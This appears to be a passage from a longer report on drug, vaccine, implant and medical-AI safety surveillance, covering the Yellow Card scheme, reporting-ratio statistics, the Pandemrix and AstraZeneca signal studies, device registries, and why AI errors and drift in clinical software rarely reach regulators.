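Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Britain had no system for collecting doctors' reports of suspected harm from drugs already on sale. In 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the government's new drug safety committee, wrote to every doctor in the UK to ask for such reports. The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* reprints his letter. According to *Testing Treatments*, only doctors could file a Yellow Card, as the report form is known, at first. Nurses, pharmacists, coroners and others could do so later, and patients from 2005. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the scheme, which covers devices as well as medicines.

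In 2014 the Yellow Card scheme was receiving about 25,000 reports a year, 7% of them directly from patients, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. An estimated 85% of health professionals knew the scheme existed, but awareness is weak evidence of how often they reported the reactions they saw. The total number of reports reached one million in November 2020, according to the MHRA's *Milestone 1 million Yellow Card report for suspected side effects in #MedSafetyWeek*.

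Nobody can spot every pattern in that many reports by reading them. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, used the Yellow Card database to develop a simple statistical aid. Suppose the database holds these reports on an invented drug X:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 8 | 192 | 200 |
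| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver failure makes up 8/200, or 4%, of the reports on drug X and 500/50,000, or 1%, of the reports on other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, here 4. Evans and colleagues called a result a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. A value of 4 is just past the usual 5% significance level. Drug X has eight reports of liver failure, and about two would be expected by chance. This gives a chi-squared of about 18, so drug X meets all three criteria.

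Evans and colleagues applied the method to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably caused by the disease being treated. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The large share of known reactions suggests that the method finds real ones, but reviewers have to set aside about five signals for each one worth pursuing.

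The ratio's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how many patients took the drug. Eight reports of liver failure could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million, and the PRR would be 4 either way. Publicity can also distort it. If a newspaper story about drug X prompts 12 more people to report liver failure, the PRR rises from 4 to 9.4 although the drug is no more dangerous. And because the PRR compares shares of reports, one reaction can hide another. If drug X also causes a rash that generates 300 reports, liver failure falls to 1.6% of the drug's reports and the signal disappears.

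*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for treating the reports as a case-control study instead. The analyst would compare reports of liver failure only with reports of reactions that the drug is not thought to affect, which would leave out the rashes. This prevents the rash reports from hiding the liver failure signal if the analyst already knows about the rash, but the number of people who took the drug is still unknown.

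Under-reporting does not change the PRR if it affects all reports equally. If doctors became half as likely to report any reaction, every cell in the table would halve and the PRR would stay at 4. But a rare reaction might then never reach three reports. Reporting is also uneven in practice, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction that surprises them.

### Narcolepsy after a flu vaccine

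Finland began giving Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu, on 12 October 2009. According to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*, the Finnish sleep specialist Markku Partinen suspected that December that the vaccine was linked to one child's narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and Finnish neurologists discussed the link in February 2010. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012), which Partinen co-wrote, instead reports that he raised the question on 22 February, and that he asked whether narcolepsy was linked to the flu infection itself.

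Swedish neurologists reported cases to their own regulator that summer. The public heard nothing until August, when the regulator issued a press release on the 16th. In both countries, doctors reported the problem first and the registers were used only afterwards. Nobody was searching the registers for narcolepsy, which was not on the list of conditions that the European Medicines Agency had encouraged countries to watch.

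A hospital register could have revealed the rise in narcolepsy about two months before the press release. Before the vaccination campaign, 0.79 in every 100,000 Finns aged 4 to 19 developed narcolepsy each year, or about seven people a year in the group that Nohynek and colleagues studied. Between Christmas 2009 and the end of February 2010, doctors referred 18 children who were later diagnosed with narcolepsy, when about one would have been normal. A CUSUM chart of referrals would probably have signalled by the spring. But hospital registers record diagnoses, and children referred before the publicity were diagnosed 122 days later on average, so the rise would have appeared in the register around June. To notice it, someone would have had to keep a chart for narcolepsy, along with charts for hundreds of other rare diseases.

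The registers were good at settling whether the suspicion about Pandemrix was right. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) describes 54 Finnish children diagnosed in 2010, 50 of whom had received the vaccine in the eight months before their symptoms began. That count alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because about three quarters of Finnish children had the vaccine, so about 40 of the 54 would have had it even if it had no link to narcolepsy.

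Nohynek and colleagues studied all 915,854 children living in Finland who were born from 1991 to 2005, using personal identity codes to link primary care vaccination records to hospital diagnoses. Two experts read the notes of all 71 children with a new narcolepsy code and confirmed the diagnosis in 67. The team also checked the database against local vaccination records for 1,000 randomly chosen children and found four errors, all vaccinated children whom the database had missed.

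By 15 August 2010, 46 vaccinated and 7 unvaccinated children had first sought help for sleepiness later diagnosed as narcolepsy. The rates were 9.0 and 0.7 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of 12.7 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). This was one extra case for every 16,000 children vaccinated.

The researchers stopped the count on 15 August because the next day's publicity changed how doctors behaved. The average time from referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42. If parents of vaccinated children also became quicker to seek help, a later cut-off would have exaggerated the risk. The team repeated the analysis with other cut-offs, some as early as 22 February, and with four definitions of when the disease began. The lower end of the confidence interval stayed well above 1 in all but one of these analyses.

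The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *New Swedish Registry study confirms increased risk of narcolepsy in children* summarises a study that put the risk much lower. Researchers linked records for 5.8 million people in seven regions, 3.3 million of whom had received Pandemrix, and followed them to the end of 2011. Among those aged 20 or under, the vaccinated developed narcolepsy at 2.92 times the rate of the unvaccinated (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 4.79). The researchers suggest that the ratio was lower than in earlier Swedish work because doctors alerted by the news had started to find narcolepsy in unvaccinated children too.

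Publicity can therefore raise or lower an estimate, depending on whose illness it brings to light. The estimate also depends on which date researchers use for the start of the illness. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* reports pooled results from several European countries in which vaccinated children had 14.3 times the risk when researchers dated the illness from the first symptoms, 9.7 times from the first contact with health care, and 5.0 times from the diagnosis. Analysts of a missed cancer must similarly choose whether to date it from the scan, the first symptom or the biopsy.

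The Swedish team also checked its method by looking for ordinary vaccine reactions, which it expected to find, and found them at about six times the usual rate. It tested more than 50 other conditions and found small but statistically significant increases in several, which may be due to chance because it ran so many tests. ECDC noted that the researchers had no records from general practice and that their report did not mention checking diagnoses against patients' notes.

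England had the same harm but was not the first to notice it. More than five million people in the UK received Pandemrix, mainly those in high-risk groups and children under five. Early in 2012, Nohynek and colleagues still found it puzzling that the UK had no signal. By then, the Finnish reports had prompted English researchers to look, and they found cases through sleep centres. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports a 14-fold risk in vaccinated people under 19, or 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses. That is less than a third of the Finnish figure per child vaccinated, which may partly explain why nobody in England had seen a pattern.

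### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

Eleven years later the response was much faster. In late February 2021, several groups of doctors described patients who had both blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, after receiving AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Norway stopped using the vaccine on 11 March. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health says in *Norwegian-Danish study of rare side effects in connection with AstraZeneca vaccination published* that it acted on reports of severe cases abroad and a death in Denmark. A registry study followed.

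Doctors also worked out much of the mechanism. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021) describes five Norwegian health workers aged 32 to 54 who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose. All five had high levels of an antibody known from a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, though none had taken heparin. They came from a population of more than 130,000 people who had received the vaccine.

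The registry study, *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S* (Pottegård and colleagues, 2021), appeared on 5 May, eight weeks after the pause. It followed all 281,264 people aged 18 to 65 in Denmark and Norway who had a first dose between 9 February and 11 March. It counted hospital contacts in the 28 days after the dose and compared them with the number expected from the general population of the same age and sex in earlier years. There were 59 clots in veins against 30 expected, or 11 extra per 100,000 people vaccinated. Clots in the veins of the brain occurred at about 20 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 8 to 42), based on roughly seven cases where fewer than one was expected.

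The same study shows how misleading a comparison with the general population can be. Fifteen of the vaccinated people died of any cause in the first month, against 44 expected. The difference was largely due to who was vaccinated. Both countries gave the vaccine mainly to health care staff, who are healthier than average, and seriously ill people tend to postpone vaccination.

*Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events After the AZD1222, BNT162b2, and MRNA-1273* (Berild, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) compared people with themselves. This design, called a self-controlled case series, includes only people who had the event and compares its rate in the 28 days after a dose with its rate before the dose. Traits that stay constant, such as sex, genes or a chronic illness, cancel out. Norway, Finland and Denmark each ran the same analysis on their own linked records and shared only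 the results. In the 28 days after the AstraZeneca vaccine, the rate of clots in the brain's veins was 12 times as high as before it (95% confidence interval 5 to 27), and the rate of low platelets was 4.3 times as high.

They also checked for thigh fractures, which no vaccine should cause, and found slightly higher rates after some of the vaccines. Frail people were among the first to be vaccinated, so the timing of the doses may explain this. Whatever the cause, a method that links vaccines to thigh fractures can't support a claim that a vaccine increases any risk by 10%, though it could support a claim of a 12-fold increase.

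Berild and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether register data alone could have revealed the risk. Up to 11 March 2021, the day Norway paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, the overall rate of clotting disorders after vaccination was 1.18 times the usual rate, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.54. An analyst looking at this broad group of diagnoses that day would have had no clear signal. After that date, the rate was 2.22 times the usual rate. Doctors who had read the news may have tested more patients, and many people had been vaccinated so shortly before the pause that most of their risk period fell after it.

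In a small country, even national records can contain too few cases to assess a very rare harm. In Scotland, *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* covered 2.53 million first doses and found 19 cases of clots in the brain's veins in the whole study population, only six of them after a vaccination. The researchers could not draw reliable conclusions about a link, except that any such harm was extremely rare. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial* used linked NHS records on 46 million adults in England rather than relying on case reports, because doctors may diagnose a condition more readily in people they know to be vaccinated, which would make the vaccine look worse than it is.

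Hanne Løvdal Gulseth, a director at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, described registry studies as important for confirming or disproving suspicions that come from individual reports. Both vaccine cases fit that description, but they are a limited precedent for AI. Doctors noticed the harms because it was strange for children to be unable to stay awake, and for young nurses to have clots and hardly any platelets. A cancer missed by an AI tool looks like one missed by a radiologist, and the doctor who finds it may not know that any software read the scan. If doctors can't raise the suspicion, someone has to find it in the records. In the vaccine cases, the Finnish, Danish and Norwegian registers were used only to test suspicions that doctors had already raised.

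### Hips counted by brand

Artificial hips are a better model because registries have detected a harm that any one surgeon could easily have put down to bad luck. Sweden set up a national registry of knee replacements in 1975 and one of hip replacements in 1979. England and Wales followed in 2003 with the National Joint Registry. For each operation, the hospital records the patient's identity, the surgeon and the make and model of the implant. If the joint fails and a surgeon replaces it, the hospital records the second operation, called a revision, in the same registry. The registry therefore contains the exposure, the outcome and the denominator.

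In the 2000s many surgeons used artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket, which manufacturers expected to last longer than those with plastic sockets. In some patients the surfaces shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. From 2007 the Australian registry showed an unusually high revision rate for one model, DePuy's ASR. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in December 2009 and elsewhere in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. By then, data from the National Joint Registry had shown that roughly one in eight ASR hips needed a revision within five years.

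*Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) later analysed some 400,000 hip replacements in the same registry. Among younger women, 6.1% of one common size of metal-on-metal hip had failed within five years, compared with 1.6% of a standard metal-on-plastic one. By the formula used above for breast screening, detecting a difference of that size takes about 280 patients in each group, compared with 215,000 for a rise of a fifth in the interval cancer rate. Joint registries succeed partly because they are well designed and partly because hips fail often. They are also slow, because a five-year failure rate takes five years to measure. The ASR had been on sale for about seven years when DePuy recalled it.

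### Pelvic mesh, which nobody tracked

Surgeons in England used plastic mesh for many years to treat incontinence and prolapse, in which the womb or bladder slips out of place. Many women did well, but others developed severe, lasting pain, or the mesh cut through the tissue around it. England had no national registry of these operations. Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords, led an independent review for the government, and its report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), found that the health system had no figure for how many women the operations had harmed.

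In 2018 NHS Digital, which then ran the national data collections, used hospital procedure codes from April 2008 to March 2017 to identify about 100,000 women who had received mesh tape for incontinence and 27,000 who had received mesh for prolapse. But the codes named the type of operation and not the product, so analysts could not compare one mesh with another. The data also left out most private operations. Women who reported pain to their GP, or gave up seeking help, were not counted as having complications. England had one of the world's largest collections of hospital records throughout this period, but even nationwide records are of little use for product safety when they lack both the product name and the relevant outcome.

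The review recommended a central database that would record every implanted device at the time of the operation, and registries that track what happens to the patients. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 gave ministers the power to set up such a system, and NHS England has since worked on new device registries, including one for pelvic floor surgery. The power covers medical devices in general, so it could in principle extend to AI software that the law classes as a device. Recording the use of AI might even be easier than recording implants, because the software that routes an X-ray to an AI tool already logs each use, so nobody has to scan a barcode as a nurse does for an implant.

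### Five practices to copy

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes that AI monitoring adopt five practices from drug safety. One is repeated evaluation after approval. Drug trials rarely have more than 3,000 participants, too few to reveal rare reactions, so manufacturers must submit updated safety reports at set points in a drug's life. The paper recommends that AI tools also be retested, using data from later years, other hospitals and other clinical settings. It also recommends studying how the tools affect staff and patients, which accuracy figures do not measure.

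Case reporting should let anyone who deals with a tool report a fault, just as anyone can report a drug reaction. Each report should give the tool's version, the hardware, how the data was prepared and the sequence of events. The paper suggests that technical details could go on a public bug tracker like those programmers use, while patient details stay in a private database. Automatic logs aren't enough because they leave out what was happening in the clinic.

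Such reports are hard to combine unless everyone uses the same term for the same problem. Drug regulators share a medical dictionary called MedDRA. Without something like it, the PRR would not work, because "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" would be counted as separate reactions. No equivalent vocabulary exists for AI faults. One hospital might file a wrong result as a software error, while others file the same kind of result as a scanner problem or a radiologist's mistake.

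The paper's proposals on causality are the most promising. When doctors suspect a drug, they may stop it to see whether the reaction goes away and, if it is safe, restart it to see whether the reaction returns. They then grade the link on a scale from certain to unlikely, with two further categories for cases they cannot judge. With AI, engineers can rerun the tool on the same image under the same conditions, then change one component at a time to find the fault. Software is easier to retest than a drug. Nobody could give a Finnish child the vaccine again to see if narcolepsy came back, but a hospital can run a stored mammogram through the old and new versions of a program in an afternoon, as long as it has kept the image and the supplier has kept the old version. A hospital can do something similar with a whole department. In the case that De Vries and colleagues described, recalls returned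 to normal after a new threshold was set, which is good evidence that the scanner upgrade had caused the increase.

Rerunning the software shows why it gave a certain output, but not whether the output harmed the patient. That depends on what the radiologist would have done without the output, which no one can observe.

The last practice is telling people about the risks. European drug documents list each side effect by frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 patients) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000), with separate information for groups such as children or people with kidney disease. The paper proposes the same for AI tools, including a plain statement of any group on which a tool has not been tested. This is sensible, but an error can be labelled "rare" only if someone knows how many patients the tool has been used on.

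### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* acknowledges that AI differs from drugs in several ways. Developers have produced many models that nobody has properly validated. An AI tool's performance depends on the clinic's workflow and other computer systems as well as on the patients. Suppliers can update software far more easily than a company can change a drug. Studying AI requires access to detailed patient records, which raises privacy problems.

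Updates are the biggest statistical problem. The 688,566 Finnish children in the vaccine study all received one dose of one product, so every case was evidence about the same product. Researchers also compare versions of vaccines. ECDC mentions studies that compared Pandemrix with Arepanrix, a sister product with the same immune-boosting ingredient, but there were only two versions, and vaccination registers generally record the brand. If a supplier updates an AI tool four times a year and each version might behave differently, a year of data yields four samples, each a quarter of the size. Pooling them is valid only if the updates made no difference, which is often what the analyst wants to find out. However, a hospital can go back to the previous version of an AI tool within a day, whereas a patient with a failing metal hip needs another operation.

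Missing exposure records are a bigger obstacle for now, and the Danish and Norwegian clots show why such records matter. About seven million people aged 18 to 65 live in the two countries. At the rate Pottegård and colleagues expected, they would have about 750 clots in veins in any four weeks, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 27. The vaccine caused about 29 extra clots. With a vaccination register, the researchers could compare those 29 with the 30 expected among vaccinated people and see that the rate had doubled. Without knowing who had been vaccinated, they could not have distinguished the extra clots from ordinary variation.

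Analysts of English chest X-rays are in nearly the same position, because they know only the date a hospital switched on its AI tool, not which scans it was used on. If the hospital used the tool on only half of its later scans, a doubling of missed cancers among those scans would appear as a 50% rise across all scans, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many patients.

The last difference is that an AI tool that reads scans affects patients only through the people who see its output, unless a hospital lets it act alone. Once a nurse has injected a vaccine, its effect on the patient doesn't depend on what the nurse thinks of it. But a radiologist who checks every flag carefully will get different results from one who accepts them all, even with identical software, and the same radiologist may move from one habit to the other over a year.

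Implants are a closer parallel to clinical AI than drugs or vaccines are, because how long a hip replacement lasts depends partly on how well the surgeon placed it. The National Joint Registry records the surgeon and hospital along with the product, so analysts can see whether an implant fails for many surgeons or whether one surgeon's patients do badly with every implant. To do the same for AI, a hospital would have to record who read each scan, what the tool advised and whether the reader changed their first opinion after seeing that advice. Without these records, analysts might not be able to tell whether a rise in missed cancers at one hospital came from a faulty update or from radiologists reading scans less carefully than before, and the two problems need different remedies.

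## Incident reports and software faults in medical AI

Hospitals seldom record what an AI tool advised, so regulators learn of its failures mainly from people who notice something wrong and report it. In Great Britain, the law requires manufacturers to send such reports, but reporting is voluntary for doctors, nurses and patients. This system is better suited to catching a broken pump than faulty software, because a program can keep giving plausible answers while more and more of them are wrong.

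### What manufacturers must report

The current rules, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover devices that manufacturers have put on the market or into service since then. Older devices stay under the previous rules, according to MHRA guidance, and hospitals that build their own devices follow separate guidance.

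The legal definition of an incident includes a malfunction, a deterioration in performance during normal use, a design or instructions that make safe use difficult, and a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a decision about treatment. Drift that makes a tool less accurate is therefore an incident. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. A longer hospital stay counts as a serious deterioration.

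The harm can be indirect, which matters because a program that reads scans never touches the patient. AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents* describes indirect harm as the most probable outcome when medical software goes wrong. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* gives misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples. A near miss also counts if the same event could cause serious harm next time. Taken literally, this rule covers a tumour that the AI missed and the radiologist caught. Few manufacturers are likely to read it so strictly, since every scan reader misses some tumours.

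The deadlines depend on how grave the incident is, and the periodic reports on the device's risk class.

| Report | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | Within 2 days | MHRA |
| Death, or a serious deterioration nobody anticipated | Within 10 days | MHRA |
| Any other serious incident | Within 15 days | MHRA |
| Periodic report, class I (lowest risk) | Every 3 years | MHRA, if it asks |
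| Periodic report, class IIa | Every 2 years | Approved body |
| Periodic report, higher classes | Every year | Approved body |

An approved body is an organisation that certifies devices before sale. "Unanticipated" means that the manufacturer's own risk analysis did not cover the situation. Any maker of cancer-detection software will have listed missed cancers among its risks, so a missed cancer that has not killed the patient would normally fall under the 15-day limit, which used to be 30 days.

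The manufacturer's first report must describe the event, its likely cause and the device, including where the device is now and any unique device identifier (a standard product code). It does not have to include the software version, the threshold in use or the image that the program read, all of which an engineer would need to reproduce the error. The manufacturer must then investigate and send a final report, which has no fixed deadline.

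If a fault could cause death or serious harm, a software update that corrects it counts as a field safety corrective action, the same category as a recall, so suppliers cannot lawfully treat it as a routine update. The manufacturer has to assess the risk and send the MHRA an initial report and a draft of its notice to users, normally before it acts. It must also tell the MHRA before any investigation that alters the device in a way that could affect later tests. Installing the new version over the faulty one might well affect those tests.

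The periodic reports come closest to providing the data needed to calculate incident rates. For devices above class I, they must state how many devices are in use in the UK and estimate how many people use them and, where practicable, how often. These figures give a rough denominator, but a manufacturer may cover several similar devices in one report. The manufacturer sends the report to the approved body, so the MHRA sees it only on request, and the regulations do not require publication. Reports on class I devices need not contain any of these figures.

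### Staff report only if they choose to

The duty to report starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. Manufacturers rarely see what later happened to a patient, so they usually depend on the hospital to tell them. Reporting by hospital staff is essential but "not legally required", according to MHRA advice on the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service. Staff can report incidents through the Yellow Card site. When the MHRA passes a report to the manufacturer, the manufacturer must assess it and, if it thinks the incident was not serious, explain why.

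A regulator learns of a missed cancer only if someone notices it, suspects the software and reports it. If staff noticed half of the cancers a tool missed, suspected the software in a fifth of those, and reported a third of their suspicions, the regulator would hear of about 3 in every 100 missed cancers. These proportions are invented, but the losses at each step multiply whatever the true proportions are. Compulsory reporting would at most triple the number of reports in this example, because staff can report only the cases in which they suspect the software.

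### What British reports show

In August 2025 the MHRA told Pulse that a search of the Yellow Card database had found no incidents involving AI note-writing tools, which a growing number of GP practices were using by then. *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reported this finding and the MHRA's request that GPs report every suspected inaccuracy. A GP commented under the article that AI notes were presumably a first draft, and asked why he should report the software for a mistake when he would not report himself for one in his own first draft.

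Filling in a form for every sentence a doctor corrects in AI-written text would take more time than the tool saves, and the corrections are already on the computer. A supplier could count how often doctors change a drug name or a dose, and compare the rate between versions of the tool, without any forms. Some errors have got past doctors, and voluntary reports make more sense for those.

Fortune (2025) reported a case in London in which a GP practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, to summarise a patient's records. The summary contained diagnoses he did not have, including diabetes, and the NHS invited him to a diabetic eye screening. The tool was in the lowest risk class, whose rules required a clinician to review its output before it entered the record. The practice appears not to have corrected the errors. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England described another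 patient who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the test result had read "null demyelination", and an AI tool had left out the word "null". Healthwatch found that patients were often the ones who noticed such errors.

The NHS in England also has a general system for reporting safety incidents, called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* counts 804,069 incidents in three months, nearly 9,000 a day. Its breakdown by event type separates incidents from risks, outcomes and examples of good care, so it doesn't show how many involved AI. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has announced an investigation of note-writing tools. Its announcement, *The use of Ambient Voice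 Technology in hospitals*, reports signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to search. In reply to a freedom of information request, the MHRA said it codes devices in incident reports with the Global Medical Device Nomenclature, an international list of device types. That list has no terms for AI, according to Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Anyone counting AI incidents must therefore know the name of every AI product or guess which words reporters used.

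Ong and colleagues had tried this with databases in the European Union, Australia and the United States. They looked up the product codes of AI devices they already knew, then screened all other devices with similar codes by hand. They also tried automatic text analysis, but it was not accurate enough. The British register of devices was worse than most of the 20 databases they surveyed, because users can search it only by device type and manufacturer, and it does not disclose device names. Britain therefore lacks figures on AI incidents partly because of how the MHRA files its reports and partly because few people send them.

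### What American reports contain

The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), runs the largest public collection of incident reports, the MAUDE database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the FDA's list of AI products to pick out devices from its clearance files for 2010 to 2023. They matched these to incident reports from the same years, producing a dataset of 823 devices and 943 reports.

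Two product types account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies bacteria has 319 reports, mostly of wrong identifications, and DarioHealth's home glucose meter, which works with a phone app, has 275. The top four product types account for 82%. The paper's text states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this does not match its table of reports by product type.

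Manufacturers and others had labelled 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, and neither family linked the death to it. Many of the malfunctions reported for the meter were users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. In one report labelled as an injury, a HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart came back negative, but the patient then had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the false result to a human analyst.

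A high count may also mean only that a manufacturer is conscientious about reporting. Babic and colleagues contrast the glucose meter's 275 reports with the two reports about a system that lets hospital staff monitor heart rates remotely. In both cases, the heart-rate system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily have killed someone.

The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gives the location of the event. About 32% lack the date of the event and 30% lack the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% for reports on medical devices in general. The missing locations are the most serious gap, since a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

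To find out how many such reports concern the AI itself, reviewers read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 and that 148 contained too little information to tell. A review of the wider evidence, *From model failure to system harm*, cites an analysis of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss.

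*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found reports of harm or malfunction for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may be worse at noticing when they fail, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Since more devices had recalls than reports, manufacturers must have recalled some devices that nobody had reported. They evidently find some faults by other means, such as their own testing.

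Work published in 2026 has added more to what is known about recalls than about incidents. *From model failure to system harm* cites a cohort study of 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%), and an analysis of radiology products, of which 44.9% had received software updates. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* extends the search of MAUDE to August 2024, but its researchers still had to look up reports by manufacturer and device name.

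### Why drift rarely produces a report

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. But incident forms describe one patient at a time, and none of the 70 healthy patients' cases is evidence of a malfunction on its own.

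The same is true of missed cancers. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software checks scans of 200 cancers a year and misses 10% of them, as its instructions lead users to expect. After a scanner upgrade it misses 15%. The yearly number of misses rises from 20 to 30, but a doctor who finds a missed cancer can't tell whether it is one of the ten extra. Anyone with a full count would probably become suspicious, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about four. But if staff report one miss in ten, the regulator will receive three reports in the second year instead of two.

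Incident reports will tend to capture false alarms better than missed disease, although missed disease usually does more harm. When the mammography AI studied by De Vries and colleagues began to recall four times as many women, the extra work was hard to overlook. A tool that drifts towards flagging too few scans reduces its users' workload, which is unlikely to prompt a report.

British law provides for harm that is visible only when incidents are counted together. Manufacturers must look for trends and report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents, including minor ones they would not have to report individually. But each manufacturer chooses its own statistical method, and reports an increase only if it thinks the increase could significantly worsen the device's balance of risk and benefit. The 2024 Regulations are stricter for laboratory tests on blood or tissue,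 whose manufacturers must report any significant increase in wrong results over the error rate stated in the instructions. This rule would suit AI that reads scans very well, but it covers only the laboratory tests.

Even the stricter clause would work only if manufacturers knew the correct diagnoses. A company that sells scan-reading software to 50 hospitals can count how many scans the software flags every day, but it needs data from the hospitals or the cancer registry to know which patients had cancer. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send regulators an update every three months on changes to the training data or the conditions of use, but acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

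### Wrong heart-risk scores in GP software

Two episodes in the NHS, neither involving machine learning, show how long a fault can last when it produces no striking event. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from facts such as age, blood pressure, smoking and existing illnesses. GPs use it to decide which patients to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In May 2016 the MHRA announced that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP, had given some patients wrong scores.

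The fault was in the mapping of clinical codes, the step that turns entries in a patient's record into inputs for the formula. The formula was sound. Some of the wrong scores dated back to 2009. The press estimated that up to about 300,000 patients were affected, while the MHRA described the number as limited and the risk to patients as low. Practices had to review the affected patients and decide whether any needed different treatment.

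The fault seems to have been found as an error in the code, not because anyone noticed odd scores or extra heart attacks. If a patient's true risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years is 12% and the screen shows 8%, the GP has nothing to compare the score with. The GP would probably not suggest a statin, because 8% is below the 10% threshold that England's guidelines adopted in 2014. A heart attack six years later would not be surprising, because 8 in every 100 patients with that score should have a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

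Analysts could have checked the scores in days by recalculating them, instead of waiting most of a decade for outcomes. QRISK2's developers publish its code, so a national body could have drawn a random sample of SystmOne patients, calculated each score from the underlying record and compared it with the one on the GP's screen. If 1% of scores were wrong, a sample of 300 patients would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong score. The analysts would have had to map the clinical codes independently, because using TPP's mapping would have reproduced its mistakes.

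A second check could have used the whole country's records. Several companies sell record systems to English GPs, and all of these systems calculated the same score. Analysts could have compared the scores of patients of the same age, sex and medical history across systems. Patients do not choose a GP by its record system, so a persistent gap between SystmOne and its competitors would have suggested a software fault.

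Two later faults also came from SystmOne. IT Pro's *Errors with third-party NHS IT system led to “significant” patient risk* reports that one left more than 20,000 records out of date, while the other involved cancelled prescriptions and may have led to patients receiving the wrong medication. More than 2,600 practices used the system, so one mistake by the supplier could affect a large part of the country. Because so many practices share the system, a fault is also easier to find in national data than in any one practice's.

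Clinical AI depends on similar mappings, and a hospital can test them in much the same way. It can store a few hundred cases with the tool's original outputs and rerun them whenever the supplier or the hospital's IT staff change something. An unexpected difference in the outputs means that the software or its inputs have changed. The test cannot detect changes in the hospital's patients, because the stored cases stay the same.

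### Missed invitations to breast screening

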